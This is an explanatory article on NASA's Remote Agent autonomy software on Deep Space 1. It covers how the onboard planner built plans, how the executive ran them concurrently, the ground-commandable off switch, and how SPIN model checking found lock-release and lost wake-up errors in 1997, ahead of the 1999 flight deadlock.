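# Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: how NASA checked its onboard planner and executive, and why the software deadlocked in flight in 1999

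## What Remote Agent was and the terms needed to follow the story

Remote Agent was a control program that NASA tried out on a working spacecraft, Deep Space 1, in May 1999. Ground controllers gave it goals, and it worked out on board which activities would meet them, issued the commands, monitored the results and made a new plan when the old one failed. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, call the flight test the first time an artificially intelligent agent controlled a NASA spacecraft. Two NASA centres in California, Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, built the software together.

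NASA launched Deep Space 1 on 24 October 1998 as the first flight of its New Millennium Program, which tested new technology in space so that later science missions could rely on it. The spacecraft carried 12 new technologies, according to a press release that JPL (the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission) issued on 17 May 1999, the day Remote Agent took over. They included Remote Agent and an ion engine, which pushes weakly but can run for months. Remote Agent ran only during a period reserved for it in the mission schedule, called "the experiment".

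Less than 24 hours into the experiment, one component of Remote Agent stopped making progress. The cause was a mistake of a form that NASA researchers had met two years earlier in a mathematical check of the same software, but NASA did not know of the flight bug when it flew. In 1997 Havelund, Lowry and colleagues analysed part of the Executive, the component that carries out plans, and found five errors, which they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The flight bug was in a part of the Executive they had not analysed. Pecheur's slides, *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, answer the question of whether verification could have found the flight bug with "V&V found it... two years ago!", but the earlier work had found a mistake of the same form, not the flight bug itself. The Planner, the component that makes the plans, was heavily tested but not analysed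 in this way, and it produced its plans in flight. The project relied on conventional tests for permission to fly, and the 1997 work was a feasibility study. Because Remote Agent was only an experiment, even those tests did not have to meet the standard for flight software.

### Goals in place of command sequences

Spacecraft of the 1990s mostly flew by sequence, a list of timed commands that engineers wrote on the ground and sent up. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, stresses how much skilled labour this took, since each sequence had to respect every known operating rule of the spacecraft. For example, while the camera takes a picture, the spacecraft has to hold its attitude (the direction in which it points) and keep its main engine off, because the engine's vibration would spoil the image.

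A sequence is also written for a healthy spacecraft. If a part fails, people have to work out what happened and write new commands. In *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) put the ground crew of a large mission such as Cassini, which NASA sent to Saturn, at 100 to 300 people. They attribute the crew's size less to the normal mission than to the effort of responding well to extraordinary situations.

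Remote Agent moved the operating rules on board, into a set of written statements called the domain model, which listed the possible activities and which of them must precede, follow or accompany others. Operators then had to specify only what they wanted and by when. JPL's example of a goal was "Find your position, and fire your ion engine whenever practical." A more exact one, from Muscettola and colleagues, was to take asteroid pictures for navigation for two hours every two days, give or take six hours. Neither goal specifies when to switch on the camera or how long to turn. Operators could not have set those details well anyway, because they did not know the spacecraft's exact condition at each moment. Deep Space 1 was nearly 120 million kilometres away during the experiment, so a radio signal took between six and seven minutes each way.

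Spacecraft engineers were used to checking a sequence line by line, but nobody read Remote Agent's plans before they ran. Nayak and colleagues identify its ability to compose new, untested sequences as a risk the project had to address before anyone would fly the software.

### Four components and one trip round the loop

The developers divided Remote Agent into four parts. (JPL's press release counts three, leaving out the Mission Manager.)

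The **Mission Manager** held the mission's long list of goals. When it was time for a new plan, it selected the goals for the next stretch, combined them with the spacecraft's expected state at the start of that stretch, and passed both on as a planning problem.

The **Planner** turned that problem into a plan, using the domain model and rules of thumb to guide its search. It could also query other onboard software, such as the navigation program, which supplied requests for asteroid pictures, and the attitude program, which estimated how long a turn would take. The plan left some slack, for example by giving a range of start times where a sequence would have had a fixed one.

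The **Executive** ran the plan. It broke each activity down into commands for the ordinary flight software, sent them, and checked that they had taken effect. Several activities were usually under way at once, so the Executive was written to run them concurrently, which made the May 1999 deadlock possible.

**Livingstone** diagnosed faults and, on request, proposed repairs. It inferred the most likely state of each device from its model of the spacecraft's hardware, the commands the Executive had sent, and the sensor readings that came back.

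One of the test scenarios shows how the parts fitted together. The Executive requests a plan. The Mission Manager selects the goals, and the Planner returns a plan in which the spacecraft photographs asteroids, switches the camera off and fires the ion engine. The Executive starts on it, and for some hours commands go out and Livingstone confirms their effects. Then comes the command to switch off the camera, and the camera stays on. (The test team had simulated a switch stuck in the "on" position; to Remote Agent the fault looked real.)

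In such a case, the Executive can first try another method of doing the same thing, or request a recovery from Livingstone, such as turning a device off and on again. If none of that works, the plan fails because one of its steps cannot be carried out. The Executive then ends the activities in progress in an orderly way and puts the spacecraft into a safe idle state, which the papers call standby. It reports the spacecraft's current condition to the Mission Manager and requests a new plan. The Planner starts again from that condition, and its second plan leaves the camera on. The spacecraft waits in standby until that plan arrives.

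So Remote Agent was designed to respond when a plan failed. But the Executive had to be running well enough to notice the failure and request a new plan, and nothing in this loop could replace an Executive that had stopped.

### The off switch

Deep Space 1 had other work to do, including an asteroid encounter in July 1999, and the project wanted to be sure that it could take back control of the spacecraft from Remote Agent. All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software therefore passed through one small program, the RAX manager ("RAX" is the papers' abbreviation for the experiment), which belonged to the spacecraft's own software. The manager also started and stopped Remote Agent. To stop it, the manager cut off all messages before shutting the program down, so a malfunctioning Remote Agent could not get a last command through.

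A single command could trigger this, either from the ground or from the spacecraft's onboard fault protection, the ordinary software that watches for dangerous conditions. While Deep Space 1 was turned away to photograph asteroids, it could not communicate with Earth, so only the onboard trigger could have worked during those hours.

Two dangers remained while Remote Agent was running: it could issue a harmful command, or it could use up resources that other programs needed. To limit its use of resources, it had a fixed allowance of 32 of the computer's 128 megabytes of memory and up to 45% of a 20-megahertz processor. Nayak and colleagues write that the project was willing to go ahead in large part because of the tight control through the manager. That control protected the spacecraft but not the experiment. If Remote Agent stalled, the off switch could safely end the stall, but it could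 not resume the plan.

### Threads, races and deadlock

A program that has to manage an engine, a camera and a spacecraft turn at the same time is usually split into threads, which are sequences of steps that can overlap in time. The Executive's own papers call them tasks. On one processor, only one thread runs at a time. A scheduler runs each thread briefly, then switches to another, and it may switch between almost any two steps.

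In this example, two threads, a Worker and a Sender, share a mailbox. The Worker repeats two steps forever: (1) it checks whether the mailbox is empty; (2) if it was, it sleeps until a signal arrives, and otherwise it handles the request and leaves a reply. The Sender (a) puts a request in the mailbox, (b) sends the signal, and then waits for the reply. A signal wakes a thread that is asleep at that moment. If no thread is asleep, the signal has no effect, then or later.

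Each thread looks correct by itself. Together, their four steps can run in six different orders, or interleavings:

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, a, b | The Worker sleeps; the signal wakes it |
| 1, a, 2, b | The Worker sleeps although a request is there; the signal wakes it |
| 1, a, b, 2 | The signal comes before the Worker sleeps; nothing ever wakes it |
| a, 1, 2, b | The Worker finds the request and does not sleep |
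| a, 1, b, 2 | The same |
| a, b, 1, 2 | The same |

Only one of the six orders fails. A fault that appears only in some interleavings is a race condition. This one is a lost wake-up, in which the signal arrives after the Worker has found the mailbox empty but before it is asleep. The result is a deadlock, because the Worker waits for a signal that only the Sender can give, while the Sender waits for a reply that only the Worker can write. The program does not crash or show an error message, so an observer sees only that it has gone quiet.

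The fix is to make steps 1 and 2 a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads may not interrupt. The protection lasts until the Worker is asleep. Only three of the six orders are then possible (1, 2, a, b; a, 1, 2, b; and a, b, 1, 2), and all of them work. The fix takes a line or two of code, but it is hard to notice when it is missing.

### Some runs and all runs

Testing means running the program and looking at what happens. Each run follows one interleaving. Havelund and colleagues point out that testers have no control over scheduling, which is very sensitive to its environment, such as the operating system and other running programs. A thousand runs of a test may therefore exercise only the same two or three interleavings.

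The trade journalist John McHale reported that, according to Nicola Muscettola, one of Remote Agent's developers, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without once seeing the flight bug. If a fatal order of events comes up by chance once in 1,000 runs, the probability that 3,000 independent runs all miss it is about 5% (0.999^3000). If it comes up once in 10,000 runs, the probability is about 74%. These figures assume that timing in space is like timing on the ground. Where it differs, an order that was rare in the laboratory may be common in flight, and more ground runs would not show how common.

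Model checking is a form of formal verification, which Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues define in *Verification for space robotics* as a mathematical analysis of all the behaviours of a system. The engineer first writes a model, a small program that keeps only what matters for the question at hand. This simplification is called abstraction. The engineer then states a property that should always hold, for example that the two mailbox threads never end up waiting for each other. A state is the position of every thread together with the value of every variable. The model checker starts at the initial state, automatically computes each state that could come next, and continues until there are no new states to visit. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints the steps that led there. For the mailbox it would print 1, a, b, 2, which shows the programmer that a and b can run in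 the gap between 1 and 2.

This is feasible because many orders pass through the same states. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but they have only 121 combinations of positions (eleven for each thread, counting the start). Variables multiply that number, sometimes enormously, and a counter that can grow without limit makes it infinite. SPIN, the model checker NASA used in 1997, can cover all the states only if there are finitely many. Much of the skill in using such a tool is in keeping the model small.

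"All runs" thus means all runs of the model, so the checker cannot find an error if the engineer has left out the code or detail that causes it. Havelund and colleagues say that their own abstraction was informal and may have dropped some of the program's errors, though every error they found in the model was also in the program. In 1997 they modelled a subset of the Executive's core services, chiefly the operations on a table of locks that kept threads from making conflicting demands on the spacecraft. Everything else in Remote Agent, including the rest of the Executive, was checked only by testing before it flew.

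## Up to 1998: how the planner built a plan and the executive ran it

The developers expected the Planner to need up to eight hours to build a plan covering one week. The Executive, which ran the plan, had to react to events as they happened.

### Tokens, timelines and compatibilities

Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, describe the spacecraft as a set of state variables. A state variable is one aspect of the spacecraft that changes over time, such as what the engine is doing or where the spacecraft points, and it has exactly one value at any moment. Its history over the planning period is a timeline, which consists of tokens laid end to end. A token has four parts:

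T = ⟨v, P(x), s, e⟩

Here v is the state variable, P is a procedure with parameters x, and s and e are the start and end times, with s no later than e. The token for thrusting in direction B is ⟨Engine, Thrust(B), s, e⟩. The parameters and times are variables, each with a range of possible values, so the Planner can reason about a token before the activity's times are fixed. It can also leave open which timeline the token belongs on.

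Older planners separated actions, which change the world, from states, which persist until an action changes them. The Remote Agent developers dropped this distinction. Muscettola and colleagues give the example of turning the spacecraft, which looks like an action, and holding it in one direction, which looks like a state. Holding a direction very precisely may take more frequent thruster firings than a turn, which can need only one burst at the start and another at the end. The developers used a single kind of token for both, so the same sort of rule could cover them.

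The papers call these rules compatibilities. The compatibility of a token states which other tokens the plan must contain, and when:

G = Γ₁ ∨ Γ₂ ∨ … ∨ Γₙ, where each Γᵢ = Γᵢ,₁ ∧ Γᵢ,₂ ∧ …

The sign ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Each Γᵢ is one acceptable configuration of the surrounding plan. Each Γᵢ,ⱼ is a subgoal, a statement that another token exists whose parameters and times have a given relation to those of this token. A token is legal if every subgoal of at least one configuration holds. A procedure with no configurations is not allowed anywhere.

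The relation inside a subgoal could only make two parameters equal, such as the direction of thrust and the direction of pointing, or limit how far apart two times could be. The developers kept the relations this simple so that the Planner could work out their consequences quickly.

Muscettola and colleagues give the rule, or compatibility, for taking a picture with Deep Space 1's camera. It has one configuration with six subgoals. The camera must be idle immediately before the picture and again immediately after it. For exactly the duration of the picture, 140 units of power must pass from "available" to "used". For at least that long, the spacecraft must hold the required direction, the camera must be in working order, and its mode must be "ready". Every compatibility has subgoals like the first two, because each configuration must name a predecessor and a successor on the token's own timeline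 so that the timeline has no gaps.

The model flown on Deep Space 1 had 18 state variables, each with its own timeline, and 42 types of procedure. Seven of the timelines held activities for the Executive to run, six held goals, two recorded the health of the camera and the attitude system, and three did internal bookkeeping. One of the seven was for the Planner, since making the next plan was an activity in the current plan. That activity had its own conditions, such as a fresh orbit calculation from the navigation program.

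### A small plan with its times worked out

The following example uses two timelines, a 120-minute period and invented numbers. At the start, the engine is idle and the spacecraft points in direction A, towards Earth. It must keep pointing there until at least minute 20 to finish a radio contact. The goal is one 60-minute thrust in direction B that ends by minute 110. The spacecraft must point at B for the whole thrust, and it must turn to B immediately before it starts pointing there. The turn from A takes 15 minutes.

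| Timeline | Tokens in order |
|---|---|
| Engine | Idle, Thrust(B), Idle |
| Attitude | Point(A), Turn(A,B), Point(B) |

Let t be the start of the turn, p the start of pointing at B, and s and e the start and end of the thrust. The rules become:

- t ≥ 20
- p = t + 15
- p ≤ s
- e = s + 60
- e ≤ 110

(Pointing at B must also last until e or later, which is easy to arrange here.)

Constraint propagation removes values that cannot be part of any solution. The thrust has to end by minute 110, so it has to start by minute 50. The turn cannot start before minute 20, so neither pointing at B nor the thrust can start before minute 35. The thrust's deadline also limits the turn, which has to end by minute 50 and so has to start by minute 35.

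| Event | Range from its own limits (minutes) | Range after propagation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn starts | 20 to 105 | 20 to 35 |
| Pointing at B starts | 0 to 120 | 35 to 50 |
| Thrust starts | 0 to 50 | 35 to 50 |
| Thrust ends | 60 to 110 | 95 to 110 |

The thrust can now start only between minutes 35 and 50, and which of those times work depends on when the turn starts. A turn at minute 35 and a thrust at minute 40 are both within range, but the engine would fire in the middle of the turn. A plan therefore has to contain the constraints as well as the ranges, and the Executive has to propagate the constraints again whenever something happens. If the turn starts at minute 28, pointing at B starts at minute 43, and the thrust can then start only between minutes 43 and 50.

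If the goal were an 80-minute thrust, the thrust would have to start by minute 30 but could not start before minute 35. The range of possible start times would be empty, so this arrangement of tokens cannot work.

### The planning loop

The Planner starts with a candidate plan, which contains an initial token on each timeline and the goals. Many goals arrive as floating tokens, meaning tokens that do not yet have a place on a timeline. Beside the candidate the Planner keeps a list of flaws, the decisions it still has to make. Jónsson and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

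| Flaw | Possible repairs | What the repair can add |
|---|---|---|
| A variable with several possible values | Narrow it to some of them | A choice of configuration, once it is clear which compatibility applies |
| A floating token | Insert it between two neighbours on a timeline | New limits on the order of tokens |
| An open choice between configurations | Pick one | All the subgoals of that configuration |
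| An unsatisfied subgoal | Use a token already in the plan, or add a new one | The new token's own flaws |

The loop itself is short:

1. Apply a test, the plan identification function, to the candidate. The result is true, false or unknown.
2. If the result is true, return the candidate as the plan.
3. If it is false, give up this candidate, go back to the most recent choice and try the next option there. (This is chronological backtracking.)
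4. If it is unknown, pick a flaw, choose a repair, apply it, propagate the constraints, and return to step 1.

In the example, the goal is a floating Thrust(B) token, which the Planner inserts on the engine timeline. The token's compatibility requires a Point(B) token, and none exists, so the Planner adds one after Point(A). Point(B) also needs a turn to B just before it. The Planner adds that turn, sets its starting direction to A, and uses the existing Point(A) as its predecessor. With the 60-minute thrust, the test then returns true. With the 80-minute thrust, propagation empties a range as soon as the Planner adds the turn, and the test returns false. The Planner backs up through its earlier choices, finds no alternative and reports failure.

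On the spacecraft, the Planner could sometimes give up a goal instead. The navigation program supplied its asteroid pictures as floating tokens, and the Planner began to reject them when no time was left in the period set aside for pictures.

The flown test returned false if propagation found a contradiction. It returned true if propagation found none, every token had a full set of satisfied subgoals, and every variable except the times had a single value. Otherwise it returned unknown. By definition, if a candidate tests false, every extension of it does too, so the Planner can abandon that branch without missing a valid plan.

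Jónsson and colleagues prove that the general procedure is complete, meaning that it can find a valid plan whenever one extends the starting candidate. Their proof assumes an adviser who already has a valid plan and uses it to make each choice. It therefore shows that a correct series of choices exists, but not that a real search will find it in reasonable time.

### Why only the times stayed open

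A plan can leave open more than times. For example, it could let the Executive decide in flight which of two configurations to use. But the Executive would then have to check that at least one way of filling in the rest of the plan would work, and Jónsson and colleagues point out that this can take as much computation as planning in the first place.

At the other extreme, a plan could fix everything, including times. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues write in *Next Generation Remote Agent Planner* that if the time allotted to an activity is close to its estimated duration, any delay breaks the plan, and if the allotment is generous, the spacecraft wastes time.

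The compromise was to fix every variable except the start and end times. This leaves a simple temporal network, a set of times with upper and lower limits on the differences between them. If propagation leaves every time in such a network with at least one possible value, a complete schedule exists, which is not guaranteed for constraint networks in general. The Planner can therefore be certain that a finished plan's timing is workable, and the Executive can keep adjusting the times with fast calculations.

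The Executive had to process events quickly because it could not distinguish two events that were closer together than the time it took to process one. Muscettola and colleagues describe a last step in which the Planner converted the network into an equivalent one that minimized propagation during execution.

Flexible times were useful when the Executive could choose a moment within the range, but it could not choose how long an engine warm-up took. According to *Robust Periodic Planning and Execution for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Pell, Gat and colleagues, 1997), the warm-up could last up to ten minutes, and its actual duration became known only when the engine came on. The planned activities included enough time for the worst case, while the developers worked on a way to plan for such uncertainty explicitly.

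### What fast search cost

Jónsson and colleagues report a plan with 154 tokens, 288 variables and 232 constraints. The Planner examined 649 search nodes (candidate plans) to find it. Its search efficiency, the minimum number of nodes needed divided by the number examined, was 64%, so about 234 of the nodes were unnecessary. Muscettola and colleagues had reported the same node count and efficiency in 1998, for plans of up to 156 tokens, so the figures probably describe a plan from before launch.

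The basic search engine mostly picked at random where it had a choice, and it could not produce the plans the experiment needed. The developers added search-control rules, which set the order in which the Planner took up flaws and tried repairs. One rule covers a camera's "ready" state, which needs a "turning on" token before it. The Planner first tries to add that token in the earliest possible gap, then tries to use one already in the plan, and as a last resort assumes that the camera was turned on before the planning period began.

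The rules could also forbid options, for example by allowing only the earliest gap and declaring failure if that did not work. This made the search faster, but the completeness proof no longer applied, so the Planner could fail to find a plan that existed. Any plan it returned was still valid, because every plan had to pass the same test. Failing to find a plan could be serious for a spacecraft waiting in standby.

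The domain model also suffered. Muscettola and colleagues had chosen to assemble plans from single tokens, while earlier practical planners combined large pieces that people had written in advance. They chose single tokens partly to keep the facts about the spacecraft separate from advice on how to search, which they considered crucial for validation. An engineer who knew the camera could then check the camera's rules without knowing anything about search.

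Two years later, Jónsson and colleagues reported that the separation had been hard to keep. Some rules were logically correct but made the Planner search for a long time to discover simple facts, such as that a token was the first in a series of the same kind. The developers therefore added variables to the tokens only so that a search-control rule could cut off unwanted options.

Total thrust caused a similar problem. The Planner had to stop adding thrust when the plan contained enough, but a search-control rule had access only to the token being considered, so it could not add up the total. The developers therefore added a timeline to the model to keep a running sum. In the paper's example, thrusts of 40, 40 and 20 units raise the sum from 0 to 40, then to 80, and then to the limit of 100.

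These additions made the model harder to inspect, because a reader could no longer assume that each line stated a fact about the spacecraft. They also made it fragile, especially early in the project. Jónsson and colleagues compare the search-control rules to assembly language, a low-level programming language, and call working with them "painful and error prone".

### The Executive's three layers

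The Executive ran the plan as a concurrent program. Each timeline corresponded to a thread that carried out a series of procedures, and the constraints between timelines determined where one thread had to wait for another.

The Planner's model left out much of the detail. Pell and colleagues explain that planning at the Executive's level of detail would have involved too many combinations, so the model merged some states, omitted some subsystems and used cautious estimates of time and resources. The Executive had to supply the rest. For instance, it handled the attitude system's switch to a different control mode shortly after the ion engine began to thrust, and the switch back when the thrust ended. The Planner also put in more thrust tokens than the spacecraft might need, and the Executive skipped the remainder once the spacecraft had gained enough speed.

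The Executive's code had three layers. The core services at the bottom let threads start other threads, use counters to wait for events, and lock a spacecraft property against conflicting commands. The engine modules above them could run any plan, and included the plan runner, which worked through the plan's tokens. The mission tasks at the top contained the code specific to Deep Space 1, such as the steps for starting its ion engine.

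Programmers used the bottom layer as a language, ESL (Executive Support Language), in which they also wrote the Executive's alternative methods for reaching a goal. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (2001) describes ESL as an extension of multithreaded Common Lisp, a general-purpose programming language. ESL's designer intended it as a practical tool, not as a notation for formal analysis. The Planner's knowledge was thus mostly a list of rules that a person or program could inspect one by one, while much of the Executive's was in ordinary code, whose behaviour also depended on how its threads interleaved.

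### One plan, two executives

Pell and colleagues describe a deadlock that arises if the Executive follows a correct plan too literally. In their example, the attitude timeline has Point(A) followed by Turn(A,B). Pointing has no natural end, so Point(A) should last until the turn is ready to start. But the turn must follow the pointing, so it is not ready to start until Point(A) has ended. Each token waits for the other, and the spacecraft points at A forever.

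The plan has no flaw because every compatibility holds and no time range is empty. Unlike a lost wake-up, this deadlock occurs in every interleaving, so a single test that includes a turn would reveal it.

The developers avoided it in the routine that ran each token:

1. Wait until the token's start window opens.
2. Wait for its start conditions. If the window closes first, report a failure.
3. Signal that the token has started.
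4. Bring about the condition that the token represents, for example by switching on a device.
5. Start a separate thread to maintain that condition.
6. Wait until the end window opens.
7. Wait for the token's end conditions.
8. Wait for the next token's start conditions, except those that refer to the end of this token.
9. Stop the maintenance thread and clean up.
10. If the end window has closed, report a failure. Otherwise signal that the token has ended.

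The exception in step 8 breaks the circle. Point(A) no longer waits for a condition that only its own end can satisfy.

Step 4 deals with another difference between the plan and the spacecraft. A plan may show a device going from off to on instantly, but real devices take time to switch on, so an activity that starts at that instant and needs the device may fail. One remedy is to add a "turning on" token to the model, as the flown model did for the camera, but each extra token makes the Planner's search larger. The alternative is to have the Executive switch the device on as part of running the "on" token, which makes the token's meaning depend partly on the Executive's code.

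Jónsson and colleagues define a plan relative to the executive that will run it. A candidate is a plan for a given executive if and only if that executive's plan identification function returns true. They consider the traditional approach unrealistic because it judges a plan only by the plan itself and the domain model. A simple executive may be able to run a plan with fixed times, but a plan that leaves choices open needs an executive that can make those choices in time.

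The Planner's guarantee is therefore only as good as the match between the test and the real Executive. The test used in flight checked the time network, the subgoals and the remaining variables. It did not cover the plan runner's ten steps, the maintenance threads or the locks, so a plan could pass every check and still go to an Executive whose threads were about to deadlock.

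## April and May 1997: a model checker finds five errors in the executive

In April and May 1997, Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix of NASA's Ames centre carried out a feasibility study, searching part of the Executive's core services for faults that arise when threads run together. Remote Agent was still an early prototype, and launch was a year and a half away. *Verification and validation of AI systems that control deep-space spacecraft* (Lowry, Havelund and Penix, 1997) describes broader research on both the core services and the concurrent programs that ran on top of them.

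### How SPIN searches a model

The researchers used SPIN, a model checker by Gerard Holzmann. Its users write models in PROMELA, which, according to InformIT's *An Overview of PROMELA*, is not a programming language and lacks conveniences such as functions that return values. SPIN turns the model into a C program that does the searching, as *Model checking for formal verification of space systems* explains.

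A PROMELA model consists of processes, which stand for the threads of the real program. Each process is a series of small steps, and processes exchange data through shared variables or message queues of limited length. At any moment, some processes may be unable to take their next step, for example because they are waiting for a signal. According to RTEMS's *Modelling with Promela*, the scheduler may pick any process that is able to move after every step. A real scheduler follows only one of these choices, but SPIN goes back and tries the others too.

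It does this depth first:

1. From the current state, take one possible step and compute the state that results.
2. If that state is new, store it and continue from there.
3. If it is already in the store, go back to the previous state and try a different step.
4. Stop on reaching a violation, or when no untried step remains anywhere.

Like SPIN, the Planner backs up when a branch leads nowhere, but it can stop as soon as it finds a plan that works. Unless SPIN finds an error, it has to visit every reachable state before it can report that the model is correct.

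When SPIN finds a violation, it prints the steps that led to it, called an error trace. The user can replay the trace in a simulator, statement by statement, and see how the threads reach the violation.

SPIN keeps the search small with state compression, which stores each visited state in fewer bytes, and partial-order reduction, which skips alternative orders of steps when the order makes no difference. For example, if five threads each set a variable that no other thread uses, the five steps can run in 120 orders that together pass through 32 states, but every order ends in the same state. SPIN can follow a single order, which passes through six states. It has to try other orders only where one thread's step can affect another's, and race conditions can arise only there.

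Havelund, Lowry and Penix needed both classes of property that SPIN can check, which Holzmann distinguishes in *Using SPIN* as safety and liveness. A safety property rules out some bad state, such as one in which a thread has ended but still holds a lock, so reaching that state once refutes the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so refuting it takes a whole run in which the good thing never happens.

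### Locks, a database and a daemon

The Executive used locks to prevent conflicts, such as one thread switching the camera on while another switched it off. Each lock applied to a spacecraft property, such as "the camera is on". (These are different from the properties that SPIN checks.) Before bringing about a spacecraft property, a thread had to lock it by making an entry in a shared lock table. The thread then achieved the property, for example by switching the camera on, before starting its main work. A field in the table recorded whether the property had been achieved.

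A property could fail later, while a thread still depended on it. To notice this, the Executive kept a database of all the properties that were true on board at the time. The lock table contained what the threads were relying on, and the database contained what was the case. Comparing the two gave these possibilities:

| Locked? | Achieved? | True in the database? | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | Either | No thread relies on the property |
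| Yes | No | No | A thread is still bringing it about |
| Yes | No | Yes | It holds, and the table does not yet show it as achieved |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal operation |
| Yes | Yes | No | The property is broken |

Only the last row requires action. Without the "achieved" field, the Executive would have raised an alarm whenever a thread had locked the camera but not yet switched it on.

A daemon, a background thread that sleeps until it has work to do, compared the lock table with the database. A change to either one woke it. If it found a broken property, it started a recovery and interrupted the threads that depended on the property. For example, if the camera turned off while a thread was taking a picture, the daemon would interrupt that thread. If the daemon missed the change, the thread would continue as if the camera were working.

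### From 3,000 lines to 500

SPIN could not read the Executive's Lisp code, so the researchers translated it by hand into PROMELA. The Lisp program was about 3,000 lines long and the PROMELA model 500. The model was shorter because the researchers kept the important operations on the lock table and dropped most other details. Havelund and colleagues liken this to program slicing, a technique that strips a program down to the statements that matter for a chosen purpose. The researchers also allowed only a small number of threads and spacecraft properties. PROMELA is not more compact than Lisp, and the daemon takes up more lines in PROMELA.

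The modellers did this before deciding which properties to check. A modeller normally starts from a property and keeps whatever could affect it, but they had to guess which parts of the program would be interesting. This helped in one respect, since nobody had shaped the model to confirm a particular suspicion.

The daemon's counters rose with every event, without limit, but SPIN needs a finite model. The PROMELA version therefore stored the daemon's count in a byte, which has only 256 possible values.

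The translation also exposed a gap in SPIN. Lisp programmers build their programs out of functions, and PROMELA then had nothing comparable. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* credits the Remote Agent work with motivating a new feature, the inline procedure, which is a named fragment of a model that SPIN copies in wherever the modeller uses the name. A newsletter for SPIN users, hosted by Netlib (1998), explains how to use it in version 3.2.

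### Two properties to check

The researchers stated two requirements, one about locks and one about broken spacecraft properties.

The **release property** requires a thread to release all its locks before it ends. The researchers expressed this safety property as an assertion, a statement inserted in the model at a point where it must be true. They ended each thread with an assertion that the thread held no locks. SPIN tests an assertion whenever a run reaches it.

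The **abort property** requires that if a locked spacecraft property breaks, every thread relying on it ends, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it. An assertion cannot express this, because at the moment of the break the threads are still running, and rightly so. The requirement concerns what happens afterwards. The researchers therefore wrote it in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds over time:

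□ (property_broken → ◇ tasks_informed)

The sign □ means "at every moment of the run" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The formula therefore means that whenever a spacecraft property is broken, all the threads that depend on it (the formula's "tasks") will at some point have that information.

SPIN checks such a formula by looking for a run that makes it false. It first forms the negation:

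◇ (property_broken ∧ □ ¬tasks_informed)

A run violates the abort property if a spacecraft property is broken at some moment and the threads are never informed from then on. SPIN turns this condition into a machine with two states, which it runs in step with the model. The machine starts in "watching" and may move to "suspicious" at any moment when a spacecraft property is broken and the threads have not been informed. It can stay in "suspicious" only as long as the threads remain uninformed, so a run that keeps it there forever is a violation.

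A computer cannot follow a run forever, but the model has finitely many states, so an endless run must eventually return to a state it has already been in. SPIN therefore looks for a path that leads into a loop in which the machine stays in "suspicious". (If every thread has stopped, SPIN treats the run as repeating its last state.) If no such loop exists, every run of the model satisfies the formula.

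The formula sets no deadline, however. It holds whether a thread is notified of a dead camera at once or an hour later, and SPIN's search does not account for how long each step takes. Checking the abort property could therefore reveal a missing notification, but not one that came too late to be useful.

### A lock that outlived its thread

SPIN found a way to violate the release property. The daemon could interrupt a thread at almost any time, so the Executive's programmers had protected the thread's code to make sure it would release its locks even if interrupted. The protection covered everything except the release itself, so a thread interrupted at that point could fail to release its locks.

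The failure runs like this, with the camera as an illustration:

1. A thread has finished taking pictures and begins to release its lock on "the camera is on". The entry is still in the table.
2. The camera goes off unexpectedly. The database changes, and the change wakes the daemon.
3. The daemon finds an entry that is locked, achieved and false in the database. It interrupts the thread that relies on it.
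4. The thread ends in the middle of the release. The entry stays in the table.

The assertion at the end of the thread is now false, and SPIN prints the trace. On a spacecraft, the lock would now belong to a thread that had ended and could not release it, so a later thread that needed the camera off might be blocked.

Havelund and colleagues call this error "particularly nasty" because the surrounding code was so well protected. A reviewer would see that the code handled interruptions and might well move on. The error also occurs only if the interruption arrives within a very short stretch of code and concerns the same spacecraft property that the thread is about to release. A test engineer could switch off the simulated camera many times without triggering it.

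### The daemon's lost wake-up

One violation of the abort property, in the daemon, had the same form as the error that later occurred in flight. It was a lost wake-up, like the one in the mailbox example, even though the daemon's programmers had taken a precaution against it.

To catch changes that happened while the daemon was busy checking the table, the programmers gave each kind of event a counter, which went up by one with every signal whether or not anyone was listening. The daemon remembered the sum of the two counters, for the lock table and the database, and compared it with the current sum before going to sleep. Its loop was:

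1. Compare the lock table with the database, and recover if they disagree.
2. Add up the two counters and compare the result with the remembered sum.
3. If it has changed, remember the new sum and go back to step 1.
4. If it has not changed, sleep until the next signal, then go back to step 1.

Suppose the remembered sum is 7 when an event raises the real sum to 8 and wakes the daemon. The daemon checks the table, finds that the sums differ, remembers 8 and checks the table again. This time the sums match, so it sleeps. If another event arrives during either check, the sums differ again and the daemon checks the table again. The daemon therefore doesn't miss changes that happen during a check, which can take a while.

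The precaution fails in the moment between the comparison in step 2 and the sleep in step 4. This is the order of events that SPIN's trace contained, with example numbers added:

| Order | Daemon | Rest of the spacecraft | Current sum | Remembered sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the table against the database and finds no disagreement | | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | Compares the sums and finds them equal, so its next step is to sleep | | 8 | 8 |
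| 3 | | The camera goes off, and the database changes | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | | A signal goes out and raises the counter, but no thread is asleep to receive it | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | Goes to sleep | | 9 | 8 |

Now the lock table shows a thread relying on the camera, the database shows the camera off, and the daemon is asleep. The two sums differ, which is evidence of a missed event, but only the daemon compares them, and only when it is awake.

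SPIN could find this gap without anyone suspecting it, because the PROMELA model treats the comparison and the call that puts the daemon to sleep as separate steps, and between any two steps SPIN tries every other process that can run. If the modellers had merged these two steps, which would have been a natural simplification, the model would not have contained the gap and SPIN would have missed it.

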